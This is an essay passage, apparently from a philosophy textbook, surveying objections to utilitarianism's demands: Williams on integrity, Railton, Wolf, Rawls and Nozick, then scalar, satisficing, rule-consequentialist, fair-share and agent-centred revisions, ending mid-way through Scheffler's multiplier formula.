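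Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a foreign guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim can't overpower anyone, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

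Act utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought it was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. His objection in both cases was that utilitarians find the answer obvious and leave out a consideration that other people think matters, namely that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does.

The theory leaves this out because it judges acts by the states of affairs that result. If things will be worse when Jim refuses, he is responsible for that, even though the harm comes about through Pedro's decision to fire. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility: people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about. He granted that Jim could have prevented the deaths, and that the relatives of the dead could truly say so. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, since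 Pedro's own aims put Jim in his position, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative.

Williams then asked what it is like to make decisions this way. A utilitarian wants to bring about the best outcome, but outcomes are good partly because people get what they care about, so the aim would be empty unless some people cared about something else. People can give up much of what they care about fairly easily, but not what Williams called "commitments", the things around which a person has built a life, such as another person, a cause, a career or even the pursuit of danger. When other people's aims turn the calculation against a commitment, a utilitarian has to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many and give it up. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone. A person acts from his convictions, and to make him set them aside whenever the total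 requires it is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

Williams thought utilitarians couldn't meet this objection by including George's distress in the calculation. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's feelings, then by utilitarian standards his guilt about taking it rests on a mistake. Williams compared this with prejudice. Suppose most people in a society can't bear the sight of a small, harmless minority. A utilitarian who counted their discomfort at full weight might have to favour removing the minority, so he has good reason to discount feelings that rest on views he regards as irrational. But then he must discount George's guilt as well. George also experiences his revulsion as a way of seeing that the work is wrong, rather than as a discomfort he would like to be rid of.

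Williams's main target is premise 1, which assumes that one can determine what a person should do from a ranking of outcomes, rather than premise 3, which gives the agent's own welfare the same weight as anyone else's. He does trace negative responsibility to an extreme form of impartiality, on which "it's me" is never a moral reason, but giving the agent's welfare extra weight wouldn't meet his complaint. If George could count his own satisfactions three times over, as Ana did in the invented case with the holiday money, his opposition to the weapons would still be an item in a sum. Williams wanted George to begin by trying to understand his reaction, rather than discount it or add it to the sum.

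George is also an odd example of self-sacrifice, because the job would pay him properly, relieve his wife and help his children, and by most measures of welfare he would be better off in it. In a later essay, *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams addressed more directly what a person can be asked to lose. He argued that some projects, which he called ground projects, give people their reason to care about the future at all. An impartial morality might require someone to give up such a project for the good of the world, and Williams thought that at some point this becomes unreasonable to expect, because she would be giving up her reason to care about the world's future.

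### Railton's reply

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) is the most influential answer to Williams. Railton takes the worry seriously and begins with John, who is devoted to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him for it, John explains that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anybody. His reasoning isn't selfish, but Anne might well be hurt to overhear it, since she might have hoped that he did these things for her.

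Juan, another husband in Railton's examples, says he does things for Linda because he loves her. When his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save everyone by themselves burn out. But he adds that people can't always put family first.

Railton explained the difference between the two men by distinguishing subjective from objective consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism tells people to decide by working out which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism says that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent came to choose it. Someone can accept this standard without using it to make decisions, and Railton called such a person a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan ordinarily acts out of love, without calculating,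 but he meets what Railton called a counterfactual condition, since he would try to live differently if he came to think that his way of life was not morally defensible. Railton gave a similar example of a tennis player who wins more by loving the game for its own sake.

Railton gives the example of Juan and Linda, who work in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan pays for an extra trip to see her. Suppose he knows that the fare would have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's low spirits and his own guilt if he stayed at home. According to Railton, Juan acts wrongly by going. But he would have stayed at home only if he had been less devoted to Linda, and a less devoted Juan might have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life. So he should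 have a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly, even knowingly.

Williams said that a theory is in trouble if its supporters have to stop thinking in its terms in large parts of life. Railton replied by imagining a demon who would punish humanity unless everyone followed Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their old theory from human memory. But the demon's threat would not make the consequentialist standard false.

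Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley (1995) argued that, at least for friendship, removing calculation from the agent's motives does not help, because the trouble lies in the standing disposition, which Railton keeps. The conditions under which someone would end a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. Railton had pointed out that most attachments depend on something, since friends grow dull or move away and people drift apart, and he denied that this makes the attachments unreal. He was right about that, but losing a friend because the two of you have drifted apart is different from losing her because her time would do more good elsewhere, and Railton himself allowed that it probably matters what a commitment depends on.

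*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Types of Utilitarianism*, describes another utilitarian reply, which it calls the subsumption strategy. On this view, the utilitarian's motive already includes direct concern for particular people, because wanting things to go well for everyone means wanting them to go well for Linda and for each of the others. This makes the utilitarian less cold, but it doesn't give Juan any reason to care more about Linda than about a stranger, and Linda presumably wants him to.

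Railton's reply defends George only in part. A sophisticated consequentialist could admire the character that makes George turn the job down, and could think the world better for containing such people. But if the other man then did more harm than George would have, she would still have to say that George was wrong to refuse, whereas Williams thought George might be right.

Nor does the reply make the theory much less demanding, as Railton admitted. He called his view demanding and potentially disruptive, and argued that how much it disrupts a life depends on how bad the world is and how little other people are doing. Where a good public system of disaster relief exists, for example, volunteers who drop everything to help may only get in the way. He also thought Williams's position unduly conservative. Many men have found that women's demands for equality disrupted their ground projects,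 and that is hardly an argument against equality. (Strictly speaking, Railton was not a utilitarian, because he counted knowledge, autonomy and beauty as good in themselves alongside happiness, but a utilitarian can borrow the argument.)

### Wolf's moral saints

Williams's complaint would not apply to someone whose only project was doing good, because she would have no other projects to be alienated from. Wolf (1982) discussed such people in *Moral Saints*. She defined a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and wrote that she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints.

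Wolf distinguished two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint is happy when others are happy and gladly gives up everything else. The Rational Saint has the same wants as most people but sets them aside out of duty. Both would be patient, kind and slow to think badly of anyone. Neither would have much time to play the oboe, read Victorian novels or improve a backhand, and Wolf thought a life without such things might be "strangely barren". Saints would also have to forgo some good qualities for reasons other than time. A sarcastic wit depends on a certain resignation about human faults, which a saint ought to be trying to correct. Fine cooking takes labour that could always have gone to something more useful.

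Wolf thought the problem was more than the lack of balance an Olympic swimmer might have. The swimmer gives up other things for something she wants more, while the desire to be as good as possible demotes all other desires. When the Loving Saint cheerfully gives up his fishing trip or his ice cream sundae, we wonder how much he ever cared about it, and when the Rational Saint gives them up, we suspect some form of self-hatred.

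She then asked whether utilitarians have to aim at sainthood. She thought they need not promote it as a policy for everyone, because a world full of saints would probably be less happy than a world of people with varied interests. Individual utilitarians would find it harder to avoid, because the happiness that they and their neighbours would get from their living a fuller life is tiny beside what they could do for the sick and the starving. They could allow themselves some hobbies if it helped them do more good, but they would have to be ready to drop them at any time, and they would value them as contributions to the general happiness. Wolf, borrowing a phrase from Williams, thought that a utilitarian who gardened on these terms had "one thought too many". Someone who grows roses because they are beautiful values them differently, and might refuse to exchange them for an activity that produced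 more happiness.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints are nothing like Wolf's portrait. St Francis comes across as an oddity with a strong character, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful, whereas a Wolfian saint would have been very nice. Adams thought that an exceptional capacity for joy was more typical of saints than melancholy. This is a fair criticism of the portrait, but it is less effective against Wolf's argument about utilitarians, because she deduced their way of life from the theory, not from the lives of real saints.

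Wolf herself gave the more important reply. She said that in one sense she was not criticising utilitarianism, because a moral theory can be right about what is right even if a person who followed it perfectly would be unattractive. She rejected the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. From the moral point of view, each of us is one person among others. Wolf thought there is also a point of view from which we ask what kinds of life are good to lead and what kinds of person it is good to be, and that from there the best life or person is not always the most moral one. This judgment need not be selfish. The Loving Saint is perfectly content, so he has no selfish reason to change, but some of us would still be sorry if our children turned out like him.

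On this reading, Wolf attacks none of the four premises. They could all be true, and Ruth, the accountant, could be morally required to live on $20,000, even though she also had good reasons of another kind to keep up the piano. A utilitarian may be happy to accept this, but it leaves open what Ruth ought to do, all things considered, a question that also troubled Sidgwick's readers. Wolf doubted that any further theory could settle it.

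Near the end of the paper, though, she went further, claiming that if there are moral reasons to want people to lead good lives, and good lives are not morally perfect, then any plausible moral theory must leave room for acts that are good but not required. That does conflict with premise 1. A utilitarian could reply, as Railton did about Juan, that it is useful for people to have characters that fall short of moral perfection, but that each lapse is still wrong. Whether this reply leaves enough room depends on how objectionable one finds it to call practicing the piano wrong, even if harmlessly so.

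### The separateness of persons

Suppose Ana gives up 4 units of welfare this year for dental treatment that saves her 9 units of pain next year. Almost everyone would call this sensible. If she gives half her holiday money to the clinic, she again loses 4 units, but other people gain the 9. Act utilitarians treat the two choices alike. Rawls thought this was the theory's basic mistake. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarians take the principle by which one person sensibly manages her own life and apply it to a whole society, as if everyone in it were a single person. Utilitarianism, he wrote, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

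Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which also describes the utility monster, a being that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. When somebody uses one person to benefit others, he thought, no larger social being comes out ahead. One person has lost and others have gained. Nozick says that the victim gets no "overbalancing good from his sacrifice", and that nobody, least of all a government, may force the sacrifice on him (quoted in SuperSummary's guide to the book).

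This objection targets premise 2, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Rawls's version applies directly to self-sacrifice, because if gains to some people cannot make up for losses to others, there is no total for Ana to increase, and B being greater than C gives her no duty. Nozick's version is narrower than people often suppose, because it concerns what others may do to a person. One could accept all of it and still believe that the soldier had a duty to cover the grenade, as long as nobody forced him to. Nozick's version also depends on rights whose basis is unclear. Even a sympathetic review, Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, criticized him for passing over where they come from.

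Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, give the standard utilitarian reply. The people at the clinic are separate persons too, and each has only one life. When the theory asks Ana to bear a loss for them, it implies only that their being other people is no reason for her to ignore them, not that she and they are the same person. If she keeps the money, the patients go without treatment, and nobody compensates them for that either. David Sobel has turned this point into a general argument against the complaint that morality asks too much. Nor can compensation be essential, because most people accept taxes that take from the rich to help the poor. David Brink noted that Rawls's own theory of justice often requires the wealthy to make sacrifices without compensation.

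Chappell and Meissner also point out that many utilitarians never made the argument Rawls described, which extends one person's prudence to society, so refuting it would not refute their other grounds for the theory. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) makes the same point against Nozick. One need not believe in a social being to think that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. It is enough to believe, as most people do, that it is worse for ten people to be harmed than for one to be harmed in the same way.

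Some utilitarians add that people would agree to such trade-offs in advance if they did not know whether they would gain or lose, because the trade-offs would give each of them the best prospects. This argument seems weaker to me. The person who loses was never in that position, and telling her she would have agreed does not compensate her.

The complaint can also be taken to mean that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. She sees that the total will be the same either way and feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her indifference is clearly wrong, but they argue that utilitarianism doesn't commit her to it. A utilitarian can value each person's welfare as a distinct good, and should feel torn between the two. They compare such a utilitarian to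 an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. She may be right to do it, but she will still regret losing the painting.

This reply is convincing about regret but less so about the chambermaid. She can grant that Godwin would have been sorry to lose her and still ask why the combined benefit to Fénelon's readers should decide whether she lives. Whether to add up benefits in this way is a separate dispute about aggregation. Chappell and Meissner think that refusing to add them leads to worse results than adding them.

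### Which complaints are about the size of the cost

If the soldier could have saved his comrades by kicking the grenade into a ditch at no risk, nobody would call doing so optional. Urmson's case depends on the soldier's sacrifice being very large, so his complaint comes closest to the demandingness objection, the charge that utilitarianism asks too much. But he also thought that people can go a little beyond duty through acts of generosity or forgiveness that require little sacrifice, so the size of the sacrifice can't be his whole explanation of why some acts are optional.

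The other objections would still apply if the sacrifices were small. George would gain from the job he hates, and Williams treated the apparently boundless duty to improve the world as a real but separate question. Only his later argument about ground projects depends on what a person loses, and there the kind of loss matters more than the amount. Wolf's Loving Saint does not mind what he gives up. Rawls and Nozick object to how utilitarians weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and Nozick would have objected to someone taking even the chambermaid's shilling by force.

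A utilitarian who found a way to ask for less might therefore satisfy Urmson but still have to answer the other objections. Tanyi argues in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* that a theory can ask for very little and still violate a person's integrity. He also argues that someone could answer Williams and Rawls completely without making consequentialism any less demanding.

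## Consequentialist theories changed so that they ask for less

Some consequentialists agree with act utilitarians about which outcomes are best but reject premise 1, that one must always do the act with the best outcome. On these views, Ruth, the accountant, still may not count her own welfare for more than a stranger's, but living on $40,000 and saving four children a year need not be wrong just because living on $20,000 would save eight.

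### Norcross's scalar view

The most radical change is to drop moral requirements. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, proposed that utilitarians should rank a person's possible acts from best to worst, and measure how much better some are than others, without calling any of them right, wrong or required. On this view, the more good an act does, the stronger the moral reason to do it, and there is no further moral fact about the act.

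On this view, it is better for Ruth to give $20,000 than nothing, because it saves about four lives a year, and better still to give $36,000, because it saves nearly four more. If she keeps everything, she does much worse than she could have, but she breaks no duty. Norcross's own example is a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village, where he could help at great risk to himself. Going is the best thing he can do, but morality doesn't require it. Still, Norcross would not call him "completely unstained morally" if he stayed at home.

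Norcross's main argument is that a line between right and wrong makes no difference to anything a utilitarian cares about. Suppose Smith and Jones have the same income and each has a duty to give 10% of it. Smith is deciding between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. A utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them to give more has no reason to choose Smith, even though only Smith would cross the line, because the extra money does the same good whoever gives it. If the line mattered, it should sometimes outweigh a small difference in the amount raised. But suppose the duty is to give $10,000, and Smith is choosing between $9,000 and $10,000 while Jones is choosing between $7,999 and $9,000. Persuading Jones would raise one dollar more, and no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith, even though Jones will fall short of his duty either way.

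As *Is Norcross Right about Right?* argues in reply, the example shows only that a bystander has no extra reason to get Smith over the line between wrong and right. Smith may still care whether he has done what he had to do. People who draw that line can still rank the acts below it. A maximizer, for example, can hold that giving $100 and giving $500 are both wrong, that the first is worse, and that murder is worse than either.

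Norcross answered the worry that a morality without requirements can't guide anybody by pointing out that reasons which come in degrees guide people all the time. If he thinks cauliflower is better for him than pizza, that affects what he eats, and affects it more the bigger he takes the difference to be. That seems right, but ordering the pizza isn't forbidden, and on the scalar view murder isn't either, though it is far worse than the alternatives. The scalar view therefore removes the ban on killing Ruth along with the demand on her. Norcross allowed that people may be happier if they go on talking of right and wrong, and in later work he added an account on which an act is right if it does at least as well as whatever alternative the conversation makes relevant. Ruth's $20,000 would then be right among colleagues who give nothing and wrong among friends who give half their pay, and as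 the same critic notes, in some conversations the old demand comes back in full. Another critique, *Degrees and Demands*, argues that morality does make demands, and that the demands themselves sometimes come in degrees.

### Good enough

In the 1980s Michael Slote proposed a less drastic change, called satisficing consequentialism. On this view, an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even when the agent could have produced a better one. In the simplest version, an act is permissible if its outcome reaches a set level of total welfare. If no available act would reach that level, the agent must do the best she can.

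Suppose that saving four lives a year is good enough. Ruth may then stop at $18,000, and if she gives $36,000 she goes beyond her duty, which no act utilitarian can say of her. But the level is the same however large a sacrifice it requires. A colleague who takes home $30,000 would also have to give $18,000, leaving $12,000 to live on, while a rich man could easily afford the same sum. *Is Utilitarianism Too Demanding?* makes the general objection that the theory still requires a big sacrifice when nothing less will produce enough welfare. One could lower the level whenever the sacrifice is large, so that the doctor may stay at home but must post a box of tablets if that would save the village. Then, according to the chapter, the agent's own loss gets extra weight, and the theory has given up impartiality (premise 3) as well as premise 1.

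Bradley (2006) argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* that the theory has a worse problem. Every version he considers permits people to prevent a better outcome in favour of a merely adequate one. Suppose a foundation is about to make a grant that will save eight children, and Ruth could halve it with one phone call, from which she would gain nothing. Four children would still live, and on the simple version that is good enough, so she may make the call. The theory was meant to spare people large sacrifices, but here it permits Ruth to prevent four children from being saved when she would sacrifice nothing by not calling.

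Tim Mulgan had already raised similar cases. In one, Achilles can save any number of people from poverty by magic, and picks a number smaller than the total because he considers that good enough. In another, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. An onlooker could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his body falls there. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is nine-tenths of the good the sandbag would do. A satisficer who counts nine-tenths as good enough must therefore permit the shooting. Act utilitarians also have to defend some killings, but only those that do the most good, and shooting Bob does less good than using the sandbag.

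Turri (2005), in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, replied that a satisficer need not accept these verdicts. He thought people are less sure what morality requires when the better outcome would take an appreciable sacrifice from the agent, and that past some point they are inclined to think morality requires no further sacrifice. Achilles sacrifices nothing by saving everyone, so he has no excuse for stopping early. Bradley argued that building personal sacrifice into the theory does not fix it either. One such version rules out the pointless phone call, but he rejected it because it lets people act in their own interest in ways that seem plainly wrong.

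### A limit on willpower

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2019) tried to repair the theory by instead limiting the mental effort morality can demand. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as anything else the agent could do with willpower up to that limit, and at least as much as anything she could do with no more willpower than the act itself takes. So she must do the best she can within the limit, and if she chooses to go past it, she must not waste the extra effort.

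Suppose Ruth's ceiling is 5 on some scale of effort, and that these are her choices.

| Ruth's choice | Willpower | Lives saved | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | No |
| Give $15,000 to the best charity | 5 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Give $36,000 to a charity half as good | 9 | 4 | No |
| Give $36,000 to the best charity | 9 | 8 | Yes, and beyond duty |

The third choice does more good than the second but is still wrong, because the fourth is no harder. The rule also applies to the cases of the foundation's grant and Achilles, because leaving the phone alone and saving the last few people by magic take no effort.

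Chappell measured the burden by willpower rather than by loss of welfare, because he thought the two can differ. In one of his cases, you could save many lives by donating part of your savings, but you have never considered doing so. In the other, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and now only have to refrain from cancelling it. You lose the same amount of money in both cases, but the first seems more demanding. Similarly, regular exercise makes a lazy person better off, but he still needs willpower to do it.

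The ceiling varies from person to person. Chappell set it at the effort an agent would have to be willing to make, at that moment, to count as adequately concerned about other people. He took the standard of adequate concern from theories of when people deserve blame. A selfish man has a high ceiling because treating others decently takes him a lot of effort, so he can't excuse himself by pleading that generosity is very hard for him. If he grows kinder, his ceiling might drop to a quarter of what it was.

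Chappell's rule also gives no protection to someone who finds sacrifice easy. Chappell imagines Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his attachments and must choose between saving five strangers and saving his best friend. Adam knows that if he lets his friend die, he will be devastated for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. Since saving the five would take him no great effort now, Chappell accepts that he must do it. Urmson thought a hero might act without effort and still go beyond his duty, but if Urmson's soldier were fearless, Chappell's rule would make his sacrifice a duty.

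Chappell thought the most serious objection was about hobbies. Ruth could do more good by putting the willpower she spends on piano practice toward the clinic instead, so the rule seems to forbid practising. He tentatively answered that giving up one evening's practice may be easy, but a lifelong policy of making an effort only for other people's welfare would be very hard. He thought anyone who would find the policy easy ought to adopt it, because other people's lives matter more than hobbies.

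*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater 2023) challenges Chappell's rule by altering a case it handles well. In the original case, from Joe Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children, and you can save one or both of them only by letting it crush your arms. Most people think you may stay out, but that if you go in, you must save both. Chappell's rule gives this result as long as saving both takes no extra effort. Slater then supposes that the second child has a cold you would catch, which makes saving both very slightly harder. Since doing nothing was permissible, the rule's ceiling on required effort doesn't rule out saving only one child, and that is the best you can do at that level of effort. The rule therefore lets you leave the other child to avoid catching a cold. In the same way, it can permit shooting Bob when the sandbag is a little harder to bring oneself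 to push and the agent had no duty to intervene.

Chappell himself had said that it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater tries several ways of building this into the rule. One is to compare each act with every other that takes roughly the same effort. Suppose a donor finds anything from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give, but finds £100 harder. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, the new rule forbids giving £50 but permits giving £99, which would save one child and buy that child some toys. If the donor has to repeat the comparison from £99, she moves up to £100, and then by small steps to nearly everything she has, the demand the theory was supposed to avoid.

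Under another revision, what a person must do depends on how much extra good each extra bit of effort would do. This fails in the case of an onlooker who hates Bob so much that she finds it agonising to choose the sandbag over the gun. Slater admits that such people are rare, and a satisficer might dismiss the case for that reason. The case of the child with a cold is harder to dismiss, because nothing about the rescuer is unusual.

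### Wrong but not blameworthy

An act utilitarian can also keep premise 1 and change what follows from calling an act wrong. *Is Utilitarianism Too Demanding?* gives a reason to think that a person can do wrong without deserving blame. A passer-by hits a man who appears to be stabbing someone but turns out to be an actor in a street play. Injuring the actor seems wrong, but nobody could blame the passer-by, who had no way of knowing. People can also be excused when doing the right thing would require a great sacrifice, as with the rescuer who won't go back into the burning building. On this view, a person *ought* to make the sacrifice, since she has most moral reason to, but doesn't *have to*, since she can refuse without deserving blame.

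*The Demandingness Objection* treats blame as something people do to each other, so a utilitarian should blame someone only when it helps. Blaming everyone who falls short of the best would probably discourage them from trying, while praising Ruth for giving 10% might bring her to 15%. This is sensible advice about how to treat Ruth, but Norcross showed that it can't tell us which acts are wrong. He imagined Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat might do some good, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done wrong.

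Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, answers that the usefulness of expressing blame is a separate question from whether someone deserves it, just as it can be useful to look frightened when there is no danger. Wrongness, he thinks, goes with deserving blame. He then accepts all three rival views. The more good an act does, the more reason there is to do it, as Norcross holds. A person ought to do whatever would be best, in the sense of having most reason to do it. But she is *obligated* to do only what she must to avoid deserving blame, and falling slightly short of the best doesn't deserve blame. To illustrate this, he asks the reader to imagine someone getting worked up over a lost penny in Utopia.

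Chappell also uses blame to answer Mulgan's objection that a satisficer who lets Ruth keep her money while children die must let her kill for the same money, since consequentialists see no basic difference between killing and letting die. Chappell replies that a killer is usually vividly aware of the victim and goes ahead anyway, which shows far less concern for others than never getting round to donating. This explains why most killers deserve more blame than most people who don't give, but it works less well for a manufacturer who knows that his product will poison a few strangers and never thinks about them.

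Separating wrongness from blame does little to help Ruth decide how much to give. An excuse is useful to someone who has already acted, or to the friends who are judging her. If she is deciding in January, she learns that she ought to give $37,000 and that people should go easy on her if she doesn't. She still has no reason to think that giving less would be permissible.

### Case's argument about reasons

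Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argued that relaxing a theory's requirements doesn't make it less demanding. A theory's demands could be the burdens it requires people to take on, or the burdens it gives them most reason, all things considered, to take on. Case thought people worry about the second kind. He compared a moral requirement that carried no weight in deciding what to do to an onerous law that everyone agrees is useless and that nobody enforces or bothers to repeal. Such a law requires a lot, in a sense, but it isn't much of a burden.

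His argument against Norcross takes four steps.

1. The scalar view gives people as much reason to avoid murdering for profit as maximizing consequentialism does.
2. Maximizing consequentialism gives them a decisive reason to avoid it.
3. So the scalar view gives them a decisive reason to avoid it.
4. The scalar view gives them the same reason to donate all their disposable income to famine relief.

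The scalar view therefore gives Ruth a decisive reason to donate all her disposable income. Norcross can hardly deny the first step, because he defended his view against the charge that it is too lax by claiming much the same thing, that the badness of an outcome gives as much reason to avoid it as the wrongness of causing it would. The fourth step is hard for a consequentialist to resist, since people die when Ruth keeps her money, just as they do in a murder. Norcross could say that moral reasons don't always outweigh a person's other reasons, and he did think that a moral theory can't settle how much weight she gives them. But a maximizer could say that too, and then the two theories would again be equally demanding. Case thinks much the same holds for satisficing.

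The obvious reply is that only a theory that classes some acts as wrong makes guilt and resentment appropriate. Case asks us to compare two theories that give Sam the same reasons, of the same strength, to do something, and differ only in that the first makes him blameworthy if he doesn't do it. If the prospect of blame is itself a burden, it gives Sam another reason to act, so the theories no longer give him the same reasons. If it isn't a burden, Case finds it hard to see how the first theory asks more of him.

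Case seems to be right about Ruth's question in January, since her reasons to give $37,000 are exactly as strong on the scalar view as they were before. He is less convincing about Urmson's soldiers, who were not asking for advice. Urmson's point was that nobody could decently reproach them, and a theory on which they deserve reproach is harsher on them than one on which they don't, whatever the two theories imply about their reasons. On Chappell's combined view, Ruth still has most reason to do the best she can and is relieved only of the blame, so Chappell more or less concedes Case's point.

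### Hooker's ideal code

Rule consequentialists judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes Bishop Berkeley, who held in 1712 that rules should be designed to benefit everyone and that each person deciding how to act should simply follow them. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) discusses Hooker's version. In that version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalized it. To internalize a rule is to be disposed to follow it, to feel guilty about breaking it, and to resent it when others break it. The effort of teaching a code counts against it.

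The best code would require much less of Ruth than act utilitarianism does, for two reasons. It would be extremely hard to bring up nearly everybody to give away all but what they need to keep earning, and the attempt would make many people miserable. Giving that much would also be unnecessary, because if a billion well-off people who took home $40,000 each gave a tenth of it, they would raise $4 trillion a year, many times what governments now spend on foreign aid. If the ideal code requires people to give a tenth, Ruth must give $6,000 a year, which saves a child about every nine months, and she may spend the rest as she likes.

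Rules that work well when nearly everyone follows them can have terrible results when others don't, or when something unforeseen happens. A strict rule of keeping promises would forbid breaking a lunch date to stop a flood. Hooker therefore thought that the ideal code would include a rule to prevent disasters, which takes priority over the other rules. One must keep a promise if breaking it would prevent only a small harm, and break it if that would prevent a disaster. In cases between these, it is vague what one should do, but the same is true of most people's ordinary views about promises.

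The disaster rule makes the theory too demanding again. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly small children. If that is a disaster, and the code requires people to prevent disasters however much they have to sacrifice, Ruth must again live on $20,000. Hooker limited the duty to aid by adding up what a person has given over time, so that she may stop once the total is a significant loss to her. But then a woman who has reached her limit may apparently walk past a child drowning in a pond if stopping would mean giving up anything that matters. Woollard argues that rule consequentialism can avoid asking too much without such a counterintuitive limit.

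A more basic utilitarian complaint is that Ruth doesn't live among people who have internalized the ideal code. A tenth would be plenty if everyone gave it, but most people give almost nothing, and Ruth knows that children will die if she stops there. If the rules matter because of the good they do, it is odd to stick to one when breaking it would do more good. Hooker can answer that his theory does not rest on an underlying aim of doing the most good. He defends it as the theory that best fits our considered moral judgements, including the judgement that Ruth may keep most of her pay. That answer is consistent, but it won't do much to satisfy a reader who came to consequentialism because she wanted as many children as possible to live.

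### Murphy's fair share

Liam Murphy thought that act utilitarianism asks too much of Ruth because her neighbours don't help. She has to give what she would give if everyone helped, and then take on the shares of all the people who don't. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposed what he called the compliance condition, under which a principle of beneficence should not demand more of a person because she expects other people to comply with it less. His principle, based on this condition, tells each person to do as much good as she can, up to the sacrifice she would have to make if everyone complied. He thought of beneficence as a shared project, and in a passage quoted in *Give Till It Hurts?* he wrote, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share."

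Murphy's principle contradicts Singer, who held that a person could stop at £5 only if the others actually gave theirs. Suppose Ruth would have to give $3,000 a year if everyone complied. Murphy's principle requires her to give only that much, no matter how many people give nothing, and her donations would save two children every three years.

A rescue example makes the principle's implications clearer. Mira and Paul are walking by a lake when a boat carrying six children capsizes. Either of them could reach all six in time. Each trip is cold and tiring but not dangerous, and all the trips are about equally hard. If both help, they save three each. But Paul walks away.

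| | Mira saves | Paul saves | Children left in the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do their share | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Paul leaves, and Mira does what act utilitarianism requires | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Paul leaves, and Mira does the least Murphy requires | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If everyone had complied, Mira would have lost the warmth and energy that three trips take. Murphy's principle does not require her to lose more than that, so she may go home after the third child.

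The fourth child could object to this. Reaching her would be no harder than reaching the third, and she had nothing to do with Paul's decision. Mira may well resent Paul, and if she does his share as well as her own, she could fairly ask him for something in return. But that is a claim against Paul, and if Mira stops at three, a child bears the loss. A further problem is that Mira would have had to save all six if Paul had never come to the lake. Because he came and left, she has to save only three, although the children need the same help and she is just as able to give it.

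In Richard Arneson's counterexample, also in *Give Till It Hurts?*, helping requires almost no sacrifice. A hundred people are drowning, and Mel and ninety-nine other bystanders stand beside a hundred life-preservers. Each bystander's share is one throw. If the other bystanders do nothing, Murphy's principle requires Mel to throw only one life-preserver, and Mel may watch the other ninety-nine people drown.

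Mel seems to have had a duty to each of the people he could easily have saved. Someone defending Murphy could say that we condemn Mel for his callousness, which would be appalling in anyone, and not for failing in his duty. But if our only objection to a man who throws none at all were our horror at his character, this defence would excuse him too, and Murphy thinks that man does wrong. Murphy has a stronger case about money, where the need goes on for years and Ruth could spend her whole life making up for what others keep. Even there, a child with malaria can ask why she should suffer for their meanness when Ruth could prevent it.

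Murphy's limit also gives no relief to people whose sacrifice would be necessary even if everyone did their part. When the grenade lands among Urmson's soldiers, one man has to cover it to save the others, and the one best placed to do so can't complain that he is doing somebody else's share. If Mira would lose her fingers to frostbite on the fourth trip, most people would think she could stop, even if Paul had never been there. The size of her own loss seems to excuse her, and Samuel Scheffler proposed letting people give their own losses extra weight.

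## Theories that let people give their own lives extra weight

### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, accepted premise 3 as a claim about outcomes. He agreed that, from an impartial standpoint, Ruth's welfare counts for no more than a stranger's and the world goes better if she gives more, but he denied that this settles what she may do. People care about their own projects and friends far more than an impartial observer would, and Scheffler thought a moral theory could reasonably reflect this by letting them act on that concern, within limits. He called this permission an agent-centred prerogative.

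He dismissed a crude version on which people would do the most good for half of their time and whatever they liked for the other half. That would divide each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist", and the egoist could spend his half torturing people. Scheffler proposed a multiplier instead, M, by which people may magnify their own losses. A person may refuse a sacrifice unless

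B > M × C.

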